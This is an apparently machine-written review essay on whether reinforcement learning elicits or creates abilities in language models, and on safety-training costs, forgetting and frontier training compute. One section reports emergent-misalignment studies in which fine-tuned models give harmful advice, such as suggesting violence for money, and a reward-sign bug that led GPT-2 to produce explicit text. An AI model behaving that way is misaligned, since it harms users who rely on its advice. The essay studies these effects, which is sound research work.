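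SFT also lowered scores on six benchmarks unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while direct RL left them essentially unchanged. But SFT improved with more varied training data. With about 23 worked solutions per question instead of one, SFT alone beat RL at 8 and 32 attempts. Among methods that used one solution per question, averaging an SFT update and an RL update at every step gave the best score at 32 attempts. It also preserved scores on the non-mathematics benchmarks, though it did worse on a single attempt.

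The 18% figure leaves out the early runs that failed, and whether a run failed depended on the random seed. In one pair of runs, the rewards during training looked nearly identical, yet one model learned to solve new problems and the other mainly learned the required format. All the models had one or four billion weights, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

### Parts and complete solutions

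In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that whether RL creates abilities depends on the state of the model when RL begins. Qu describes that state with two measurements. The first is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. The second is how reliably it carries out each step when told which step to take. Because one unreliable step can ruin a solution, the second measurement uses the weakest step.

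If a model has the necessary steps and sometimes produces complete solutions, RL amplifies those solutions, and performance improves most when the number of attempts is small. Qu places the findings of Yue and colleagues in this category. If the model has the steps but rarely combines them, the problem is composition, as in the experiment with string functions. If it lacks some of the steps, it must acquire them first, and RL on the final answer is unlikely to help.

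Qu tested this on strings of five digits with two operations. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Starting from 48213, F gives 82134 and then G gives 12134. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu trained three small models in different ways, then gave them the same RL. The table shows the share of new problems each model solved in one attempt, before and after RL.

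| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed sequences | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed sequences | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed sequences | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

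The row in which models learned F and G separately is the most informative. All three models could perform each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any test problem in 64 attempts. RL then did not improve two of them, so knowing the separate operations was not enough. With a hundred examples of mixed sequences, those two models solved a few problems, and RL then made such successes much more common.

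Gemma was the exception, and Qu found the reason in the training logs. Before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. Those few successes in 128,000 attempts were apparently enough for RL to build on. The test had involved only 9,600 attempts, so it could easily have missed an ability that rare. In practice, it is therefore hard to tell whether RL has elicited an ability or created one, since the test alone suggested creation while the training logs showed that Gemma could already solve a few problems.

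Measuring steps separately also proved unreliable. Models that had encountered G only in mixed sequences could use it there, but almost always failed to perform it alone. Qu accepts that the experiments do not yet show that measuring the steps predicts anything beyond what the rate of complete solutions predicts. The framework has no rule for setting the boundaries between its situations. Its explanation of the earlier disputes is plausible, but Qu fitted it to results already known and tested it only on small models with a toy task.

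### Mid-training as preparation

If RL needs occasional successes, developers can use mid-training to supply them. They would then choose the mid-training data that lets the model gain most from RL, even if other data would give it a higher score before RL. Qu reviews several studies that suggest this approach. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, RL helped most with tasks near the edge of what a model could already do, and using part of a fixed amount of compute for mid-training substantially improved how well the results of RL carried over to new tasks.

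Another study in that review, by Gandhi and colleagues, identified behaviors that help a model improve under RL, such as checking its work, abandoning approaches that fail and setting intermediate goals. A model without these behaviors soon stopped improving. After continued pretraining on text with many examples of them, the same kind of model improved much more under RL.

A model that scores higher before RL does not always score higher after it. Qu cites work by Kang and colleagues in which the models that did best after SFT sometimes ended up worse after identical RL. Scores over many attempts predicted the final result better. Bansal and colleagues likewise found that a base model's pass@k on a test tended to rise with its score after RL. A model that has memorised one way of solving a problem may do well on a single attempt but produce few other solutions for RL to reinforce.

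Mid-training therefore makes it harder to tell how much each stage contributed. If a developer adds worked solutions to the last 2% of the prediction data and RL then triples the model's maths score, part of that gain comes from the worked solutions. An experimenter who compares only the scores before and after RL will attribute all of it to RL.

### Recalling facts

Facts offer a cleaner test of elicitation, because a model cannot work out an author's birthplace by reasoning if it has never encountered it. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained models to answer factual questions without writing out any reasoning, and rewarded only correct answers. They removed test questions that asked about the same facts as the training questions.

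Accuracy rose by about 27% on average, relative to the starting scores. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, a Llama model went from 30.2% to 46.4%. Since the tested facts did not appear in training, RL must have changed how the model retrieves facts in general. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the original model raised accuracy much less.

With 256 attempts, the original models could usually produce the facts that they gave as their main answer only after RL. RL was also more likely to correct a wrong answer if the model had sometimes produced the right one before training. If the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 attempts before RL, the trained model gave it as its main answer about 52% of the time. If it had never appeared, the figure was between 6% and 13%. RL did not meaningfully improve the models' scores on SimpleQA, which started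 at around 4% or 5%.

The models gained most from training on questions whose correct answers had never appeared in 128 attempts. These made up about 18% of the training questions, and training on them alone produced about 83% of the full gain. RL can improve little on questions that a model already answers reliably. The models could still have been able to produce the missing answers, since an answer with a probability of one in 1,000 will be absent from 128 attempts 88% of the time. RL makes many more attempts, and Yang and colleagues saw some of these answers appear during training and become steadily more common.

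### When each side is right

The elicitation view is right about recalling facts, and about reasoning problems for which the base model already produces valid solutions in a practical number of attempts. The creation view is right when a model can carry out the separate steps, occasionally combines them on the training problems, and is rewarded only when it does. RL can then enable the model to solve longer problems that the base model would almost never have solved. When the model lacks the necessary steps, or no attempt ever succeeds, RL contributes little on either view, and the developer needs better data, easier problems or demonstrations.

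These experiments support a weaker version of the claim that capability comes from pretraining. Most of the component skills came from learning to predict text, including the individual string functions, which the model learned by predicting example answers. But a model that can solve a five-step problem only after RL has gained an ability, so it is incomplete to describe post-training as merely adding a goal.

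Newly learned combinations could in principle serve as parts for the next round of RL, as AlphaZero built stronger play on its own earlier play. It is unclear whether this could continue for long in language models. A model trained with RL on pairs of string functions scored 64% on pairs, but about 30% on combinations of three and 15% on combinations of four. To go further, a developer would have to keep supplying harder problems that the model could barely solve, and a reliable way to check the answers.

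## Experiments on whether the goal instilled changes what a model can do

The RL experiments on maths and string puzzles rewarded correct answers, so they tested whether training could make a model better at a task. If the pretraining claim is right, copies of one model should also stay about equally capable when developers give them different goals. To test this, researchers instill a goal in a model and compare its scores on unrelated tasks before and after. Most of the evidence comes from people who wanted to make models safer and needed to know whether that would make them less capable.

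### The alignment tax

Training a model to behave well can make it less capable, a loss researchers call the alignment tax or safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the first study of it to Askell and colleagues in 2021. The best-known early case is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained in 2022 with RL from human feedback, where the reward comes from people's comparisons of answers. It followed instructions much better than GPT-3 but did worse on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the RL training. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues later found losses in reading comprehension, translation and question answering.

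A year after InstructGPT, the loss of capability from post-training seemed to have disappeared. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 tested the model on multiple-choice exam questions, where it averaged 73.7% before post-training and 74.0% after. But the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, which had closely matched how often it was right, matched much less well after post-training.

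The tax reappeared in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning model s1.1-32B to refuse harmful requests. They used two sets of 1,000 examples. In DirectRefusal, each harmful question comes with a short stock thought and a refusal. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length before it answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a maths competition (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and competition maths problems (MATH-500), and the percentage of harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

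| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal lowered the model's score by 31 points on average and left it worse at maths than before its reasoning training. Not all of this decline should be attributed to the goal of refusing harmful requests.

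Five passes through the examples also taught the model to stop thinking after one short stock sentence, and a model that does this will do badly at competition maths whatever its goal. SafeChain, which taught refusal with the reasoning left in, lowered the score by 7 points, though it also worked less well. Training a copy on harmless questions with equally short reasoning would show how much of the drop came from the shortened reasoning.

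The loss in capability also varied with the model. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost only one point on GPQA after SafeChain training, perhaps because SafeChain's reasoning came from a related DeepSeek model and so resembled its own. But its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%, so it had also changed less. Reasoning training also affected safety, since it alone had raised s1.1-32B's rate of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%.

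Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tried to remove the tax. They used RL with rewards for recognising and refusing harmful requests, and mixed in maths, coding and general questions so that the model kept practising them. At each step they calculated one update that would improve safety, s, and another that would improve reasoning, r. When the two conflicted (when s·r was negative), they replaced the safety update with

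s − (s·r / |r|²) × r

Suppose the safety update would change two weights by −1 and 2, and the reasoning update would change them by 1 and 0. The two updates change the first weight in opposite directions, so the correction removes that change from the safety update, which becomes 0 and 2. For very small steps, the corrected update can't make reasoning worse.

The average over five tests of maths, coding and knowledge hardly moved:

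| Size of model | General average before | After | Safety average before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 45.9 | 47.4 | 31.0 | 82.7 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 | 44.0 | 92.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 94.3 |

These averages make the method look slightly better than it is, because the models practised maths and code during the safety training, which can cover up a loss. Even so, the 7-billion-weight model dropped from 39.8% to 33.7% on one coding test. The correction contributed only a point or two on the two general tests that Sun and colleagues ran without it. Still, these models lost very little capability when their disposition changed greatly, while DirectRefusal halved another model's score while producing a similar change. The amount of capability lost evidently depends a great deal on the training method.

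### Ability lost and ability withheld

Before safety training, Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process. After safety training without harmless examples, it refused 47.7%. Its general average fell by less than a point, so it had lost little ability and was withholding answers. When the training included harmless examples, it refused 22.3%.

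A model that is withholding an ability should show it again when something removes the reason for withholding it, such as a different prompt or a little training that contains none of the relevant knowledge, whereas a model that has lost the ability has to relearn it. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without certain biology texts clearly lacked knowledge, since making them more willing to answer could not supply facts they had never been trained on.

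Some cases are less clear. Huang and colleagues asked s1.1-32B for a Spanish swear word beginning with f, and it found one after long deliberation. The copy trained on SafeChain also tried to answer, but it produced other vulgar words and missed the right one. This looks like a loss of ability rather than a refusal, although it is only one example. The DirectRefusal copy's poor maths score is harder to classify. The copy may still be able to do the maths but no longer work through the problems, in which case a few worked solutions might restore most of its score.

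### Training models to behave badly

Developers have practised safety training for years, so instilling bad goals is a stricter test of whether goals affect capability. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. This effect is called emergent misalignment. A damaged model can also give terrible advice, so the harmful answers alone don't show whether the model kept its capability. If capability collapsed along with the good behaviour, the experiments would count against the claim that capability comes from pretraining.

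Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured both. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect, then looked for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and dangerous advice, outside the subject of the training. They scored each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

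A behaviour that rises from 20% of answers to 60% has a shift of 0.5. The capability score is the average of three tests that need no judge, covering science questions, grade-school maths and following precise instructions. Two language models also judged whether each open-ended answer was coherent, meaning that the model being tested had understood the prompt and said something meaningful. The changes below are averages over the 13 datasets.

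| Model | Misalignment shift | Capability (points) | Coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

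Llama-3.3-70B and the Qwen3 models are the best evidence for the pretraining claim, because their behaviour got much worse while their test scores changed by no more than two points. The model in the bottom row is no evidence either way, since its behaviour didn't change. Ministral is harder to interpret because it became the most misaligned but also lost the most capability, and Domingues and colleagues warn that some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence.

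The coherence scores fit the claim less well. Qwen3-8B did slightly better on the tests after training, but far fewer of its open-ended answers made sense. Writing a sensible answer to an open question is also an ability, and short questions with checkable answers don't measure it. Domingues and colleagues regard the loss of coherence as a side effect of fine-tuning, because it didn't consistently track how misaligned the models became. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

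Other studies found little or no loss of knowledge. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested four model families, including GPT-4o, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and detected no loss after training on insecure code. It used only 228 of the questions, though, so GPT-4o's estimated drop of about 2.3 points could be real. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) gave two smaller models a malicious character and reported almost no change on the same test. In *SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI-written code, fine-tuning on text unrelated to programming made the programs that models wrote less secure, but the programs worked as well as before or better.

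It is less certain that all these models acquired a bad goal. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on harmless aesthetic preferences. Only 918 of its 1,200 answers were coherent, and the usual test classed 5.9% of those as misaligned, slightly more than the 4.0% that another group had reported for fine-tuning on deliberately flawed code. At rates this low, general degradation from fine-tuning could explain the result as well as a new disposition could.

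Skill and disposition can also change at different times during training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, saved copies of models while training them on insecure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of what it would learn about writing insecure code after 8 of 40 steps, but showed no detectable misalignment elsewhere until later. Only 2 of the 12 open models became misaligned in both runs. The study didn't measure general capability, but the early and late copies show that a model can be nearly as good at writing insecure code with or without the broader misbehaviour.

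An accident at OpenAI in 2019 produced an even more direct reversal. Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to continue text in ways that people liked, and a bug flipped the sign of the reward. The researchers had told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write it. The text stayed fluent because the same bug affected the penalty for straying from the original model. This shows that a model can be trained toward a goal or its opposite and still write good English, but it doesn't demonstrate any ability besides fluency.

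### Goals introduced during pretraining

Developers can also try to instill a disposition during pretraining. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on text that an automatic scorer had marked as acceptable or unacceptable, then asked for the acceptable kind when using the models. This greatly reduced offensive output, and the models did about as well as ordinary ones when fine-tuned for standard language tasks.

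In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn their behaviour from text about AI. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 500 billion tokens of web text. For one model, they added invented documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. For another, they added documents in which the systems behave badly, and for a third, they removed most discussion of AI. They gave each model scenarios with two possible actions. On the scenarios that the invented documents had covered, the model trained on unaltered web text chose the bad action 45% of the time, the model without AI discussion 31%, the one with bad examples 51% and the one with good examples 9%.

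Guessing between the two options would produce the bad choice 50% of the time, so the model with bad examples may have acquired no preference. The 9% rate for the model with good examples plainly reflects a preference, which carried over to new scenarios, where the rate was 6%. The preference also remained after post-training, when, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with good examples chose badly 9% of the time and the ordinary model 34%.

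After identical post-training, the model given good examples throughout pretraining averaged 45% on seven capability tests, compared with 49% for the ordinary model. When Tice and colleagues added the examples only near the end, the average was 47%. Most of the 4-point drop came from two tests, easy science questions (85% to 74%) and physical common sense (66% to 55%), while scores for following instructions didn't change. Because pretraining is expensive, there was only one run of each kind, and a different order of documents might have changed the scores by as much. The capability comparison leaves out the model trained on bad examples, so we can't tell whether instilling a bad disposition would lower scores by the same amount as instilling a good one.

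### Forgetting

Training a model on something new can damage its old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small Qwen model on maths, science questions or using software tools, with either SFT or RL, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They tried dozens of settings for each method. With RL, the model learned the new task and its old scores barely changed, while with SFT it reached the same level only by losing much of what it could do before. Bansal and colleagues found the same difference in their models with one billion weights.

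Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depends on how far the model's answers on the new task have moved from the original model's answers:

divergence = sum over answers of p(y) × log(p(y)/q(y))

where p is the original probability of an answer and q is the new one. (The penalty in RL usually measures the same gap from the other side.) They studied this in a toy task, in which a small network sees a handwritten digit and any even label counts as correct for an even digit. Suppose the network sees a 4 and originally answers "4" with a probability of 60%, "8" with 20% and something odd with 20%. Training could move these to 74%, 25% and 1%, or to 1%, 98% and 1%. Both networks are now right 99% of the time, but the divergence is about 0.43 for the first and 2.7 for the second.

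RL tends to find the first kind of solution because it is on-policy, meaning it trains the model on its own current attempts. SFT trains the model to match its examples, so if they all give the answer "8", the model learns to answer "8". In the toy task, divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method the researchers used, and 71% in language models. When they chose the SFT labels to keep the divergence as small as possible, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL.

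In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), SFT caused little forgetting when the model kept generating fresh examples during training, but severe forgetting when the examples all came from the original model. The second result is a little surprising if forgetting depends on how close the examples are to the original model's answers. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that SFT does more damage when the model that wrote the examples differs from the one learning from them. Examples from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple mathematical model that correct examples can cause forgetting because SFT also copies their style. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that RL preserved more of a small model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly.

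Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, think SFT has been judged unfairly, because researchers often choose the settings that score best on the new task, and these can cause unnecessary forgetting. In one experiment on tool use, smaller steps and smaller batches lowered a Qwen model's score on the new task by 1.03 points but kept its score on old abilities 9.27 points higher. With careful settings, SFT was competitive with an on-policy method designed to prevent forgetting. This is a good objection to the idea that only on-policy training avoids forgetting. It may be compatible with divergence playing a role in forgetting, since smaller steps probably also keep a model closer to where it started.

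None of the explanations in this dispute depends on whether the new task is good or bad, which is relevant to the pretraining claim. During harmless training, the choice of step size and batch size changed a model's scores on its old abilities by 9 points. Training on harmful examples changed the average score of each of the eight models in the emergent-misalignment study by less than that, although the tests were different.

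### Loss of variety

Heavy optimisation for one reward can also narrow what a model does without making it worse at its main task, as Yue and colleagues found in maths. The reweighting formula for RL shows how a slight preference can cause this narrowing. Suppose a base model is equally likely to answer in two styles, and raters score one at 1.0 and the other at 0.9. If β, which sets the penalty for moving away from the base model, is 0.1, the preferred style becomes 2.7 times as common as the other. If β is 0.01, it becomes about 22,000 times as common, and a user will probably never see the alternative.

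The model may still be able to write in the rarer style, and a user who asks for it by name may well get it, because the request changes the probabilities the model starts from. But anyone who samples only the model's usual answers will conclude that it can write in only one style.

### Whether the results cover alien goals

These experiments all instilled the goals of characters that people have written about at length: helpful assistants, careless programmers and villains. A pretrained model can therefore represent each of them before fine-tuning. Post-training may take little compute only because it selects a character that the model can already represent. If so, the experiments provide little evidence about goals that no human text describes.

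There is some direct evidence for this worry. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of OpenAI models before and after harmful fine-tuning and found patterns that correspond to misaligned characters. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four open models, searched a million web documents for their origin, and found stories about villains and domination. Strengthening individual patterns made well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62% of answers.

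Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, disagree with this account. They found that a fine-tuned model behaves worst on prompts that the base model represents as similar to the training examples, and they argue that the effect is fundamentally different from a change of character. If they are right, these experiments may have instilled something less than a goal, such as a habit of answering badly on certain kinds of prompts. The experiments would then be weaker tests of the pretraining claim, for both familiar and alien goals.

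A comment under *Orthogonality is expensive* suggests that how hard it is to train a system to pursue a goal depends on what the system has already learned. A chat model should be easy to train for banter and hard to train for seeking power, while the reverse should be true of an agent trained on long games. On this view, the goals that were easy to instill in the experiments were easy for chat models, and might be harder to instill in another kind of system.

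However, "alien" can describe two kinds of goal. The first kind is a goal that nobody holds but that a language model can easily represent. Making every answer contain a prime number of letters is one example, since it fits into one English sentence and uses only ideas the model already has. The paperclip goal is another, and it is common in writing about AI. The objection is weak against such goals. It is much stronger against the second kind, which depends on concepts absent from the training text. Post-training would have to build those concepts, possibly from a sparse reward, and might fail. But the model could fail to acquire the new goal and still keep its old abilities.

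I think the more serious gap is the amount of training.

Most of these experiments used brief fine-tuning, often on a few thousand examples or fewer, and then tested the model on single questions unrelated to its new goal. Long RL toward one outcome could change a model much more, perhaps into the specialist that Millidge describes. None of the studies described here ran a direct test, which would involve training copies of one model for equally long toward a familiar goal, its opposite, and a strange but describable one, keeping their divergence from the original about equal, and comparing them on unrelated tasks.

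## Evidence from the training of frontier models

The experiments on instilled goals used brief fine-tuning, and most of the RL experiments used fairly small models. Developers of the largest systems train them for much longer, but they change many things at once and publish few details. The Chinese company DeepSeek is a partial exception, because in 2025 it gave a step-by-step description of a long RL run on a very large base model.

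### Reinforcement learning on a large base model

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started with DeepSeek-V3 Base, which has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. They trained it with reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning first, to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They used a short prompt to instruct the model to write out its reasoning and then give an answer. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places, but did not score the reasoning itself. At each of 10,400 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

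On AIME 2024, a maths competition for American high-school students, the model's single-attempt score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking its most common answer over several attempts brought the score to 86.7%. (*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives 71.0% for the single-attempt score, apparently from an earlier version of the paper.)

The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. These counts don't show that the model was catching its errors, but even a modest ability to do so would help a lot. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a thousand attempts. If it learns to notice a wrong step and retry it, it will finish the problem in about 20 single-step tries on average, even though it is no better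 at any step.

Longer answers also take more computation when the model is used. After 8,200 training steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both answer length and the score jumped. Some of the improvement therefore depended on allowing the model more tokens, which RL had taught it to use.

### What the base model had already seen

DeepSeek-V3 Base had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint of the same paper, explains that this text included a lot of mathematics and code, and with it many examples of written-out reasoning. DeepSeek did not deliberately add machine-written text, but some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. In DeepSeek's account, which is close to the elicitation view, exposure to written-out reasoning let the base model produce plausible solutions that RL could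 then select and improve.

AIME 2024 took place before the base model's training data ended in July 2024, so the model could have seen the problems. The team deleted any text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question, which removed about six million mathematical texts, but they acknowledge that paraphrases may have survived. Memorised answers can't explain the difference in scores on a Chinese olympiad held after the data ended, where R1-Zero scored 88.1% and DeepSeek-V3, the same base model after ordinary post-training, scored 43.2%.

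DeepSeek-V3 also scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, far above the base model's 15.6%. The base model's score may understate its ability, as happened with the Qwen models whose scores depended on the prompt format. Ordinary post-training may also have added some ability, and the scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Finding a method and copying it

R1-Zero mixed English with Chinese and was hard to read, so DeepSeek didn't use it as its main product. The team collected several thousand of its correct answers, had people and another model rewrite them in a more natural style, and used them for SFT on a fresh copy of the base model. RL on that copy, followed by further rounds of SFT and RL, produced DeepSeek-R1. The table gives scores in percent at four points. The last two rows measure how well a model follows precise instructions and how often a judge prefers its answers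 to those of a reference model.

| Test | R1-Zero | Fresh copy after SFT | The same copy after RL | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Following instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| Preferred answers | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |

In the second column, training on several thousand examples raised the base model's score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 59.0%, about 70% of the gain that R1-Zero made over millions of attempts. The base model evidently had most of the component skills but lacked a way of working that used them. RL still had to find that way of working first, since the examples came from R1-Zero.

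The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, is far better than R1-Zero at doing what users ask, about equal on AIME, and somewhat worse on the olympiad and the science questions. The lower scores could be an alignment tax, but the two models also went through different amounts and kinds of RL.

The same approach worked less well on a weaker base model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports that a 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after RL, while one trained to imitate the larger system's answers scored 72.6%. Yue and colleagues likewise found that training a Qwen model to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions expanded the range of problems it could solve more than RL did.

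### How much of the training is reinforcement learning

R1-Zero's RL was small compared with its pretraining. Even if every attempt had reached the length limit, the model would have written about 211 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the number used in pretraining. A verdict of right or wrong provides at most one bit, so all 5.3 million verdicts fit in less than a megabyte. The run took about 198 hours on 512 processors.

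Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that, until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining. Tripling post-training was also far cheaper. If pretraining costs $200 million and post-training costs $2 million, tripling post-training adds $4 million, while tripling pretraining adds $400 million. Epoch AI calculates that the new methods could match the old performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, but calls this a rough figure that is based on limited data and varies between tests.

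Developers can't keep making gains with so little computation for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could increase post-training computation tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining computation, it would reach 10% after four months and equal pretraining after eight. Tripling it at that point would double the total computation used for training.

More RL doesn't always make a model more capable. DeepSeek found that when the reward came from another neural network that judged how helpful the answers were, it kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. The team therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. They expect RL to scale best where a program can check the answer, and consider RL for tasks such as writing an open problem.

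Developers also use much of their computation outside the final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's computation in 2024 went to experiments. A post-training method may take little computation to apply and still have taken an enormous amount to develop.

### What the timing suggests

Until GPT-5, each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used roughly 100 times as much training computation as the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet did better at many useful tasks, including coding. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, because applying new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments than competition allowed. Transformer's *Where have the really big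 AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number, has also risen faster since April 2024 than before. The speedup came roughly when developers were expanding post-training fastest, and one leading model improved on its predecessor with less total training. Neither would be expected if pretraining were still the source of nearly all improvement, so the timing is reasonable evidence that post-training matters more than it did.

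However, the rise seems to have begun in April, before the new methods appeared in September. The turning point is hard to date when important models come out months apart, so the new methods may still account for much of the rise.

At the same time, developers improved their data, in some cases probably by having larger models write text for smaller ones, and they added mid-training. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, 500 billion tokens of mid-training raised a model's score on a set of real software problems in several programming languages from 55.8% to 62.8%, when the versions with and without it then received the same SFT. An outsider who saw only the finished models could easily credit such a gain to post-training.

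Tools and computation at the time of use can matter even more. RTTNews' *OpenAI Introduces GPT-6 Astra With Major Advances In AI And Coding* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest flagship model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, obtained that score with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. With the foundation's standard software, the same model scored 62.7%. The weights were the same in both cases, so no stage of training can explain the gap.

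Credit is also hard to assign when one change makes another more effective. Suppose a model scores 20% with old data and no RL, 25% with new data alone, 30% with RL alone and 65% with both. RL adds 10 points with the old data and 40 with the new, so its measured contribution depends on which data it is paired with. A record of release dates and scores contains only some of these four combinations. Mao and colleagues found a similar interaction in OLMo 2, where the same RL had almost no effect early in pretraining and a large effect later.

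Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more training computation than GPT-4.5. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 processors. In about an hour, that many processors could supply as many processor-hours as R1-Zero's entire RL run used. The report is consistent with Epoch AI's prediction, but the number of processors isn't enough to determine how long they ran or how OpenAI divided the work between pretraining and RL. InfoCity adds that earlier models played a substantial part in the training, which makes it even harder to tell where any particular ability came from.

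### Problems that no one had solved

Disputes over whether RL elicits or creates abilities mostly concern problems with known answers. Even the research-level problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 have answers that the problem writers already knew. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on Tier 4, or all but one of the 43 problems in Epoch AI's corrected set, which shows that the model can do extremely hard mathematics.

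OpenAI also says that Astra has solved several open mathematical problems. InfoCity reports this as the company's claim and mentions no outside check. Proofs are easier to verify than most claims about AI, because mathematicians can read them and a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language.

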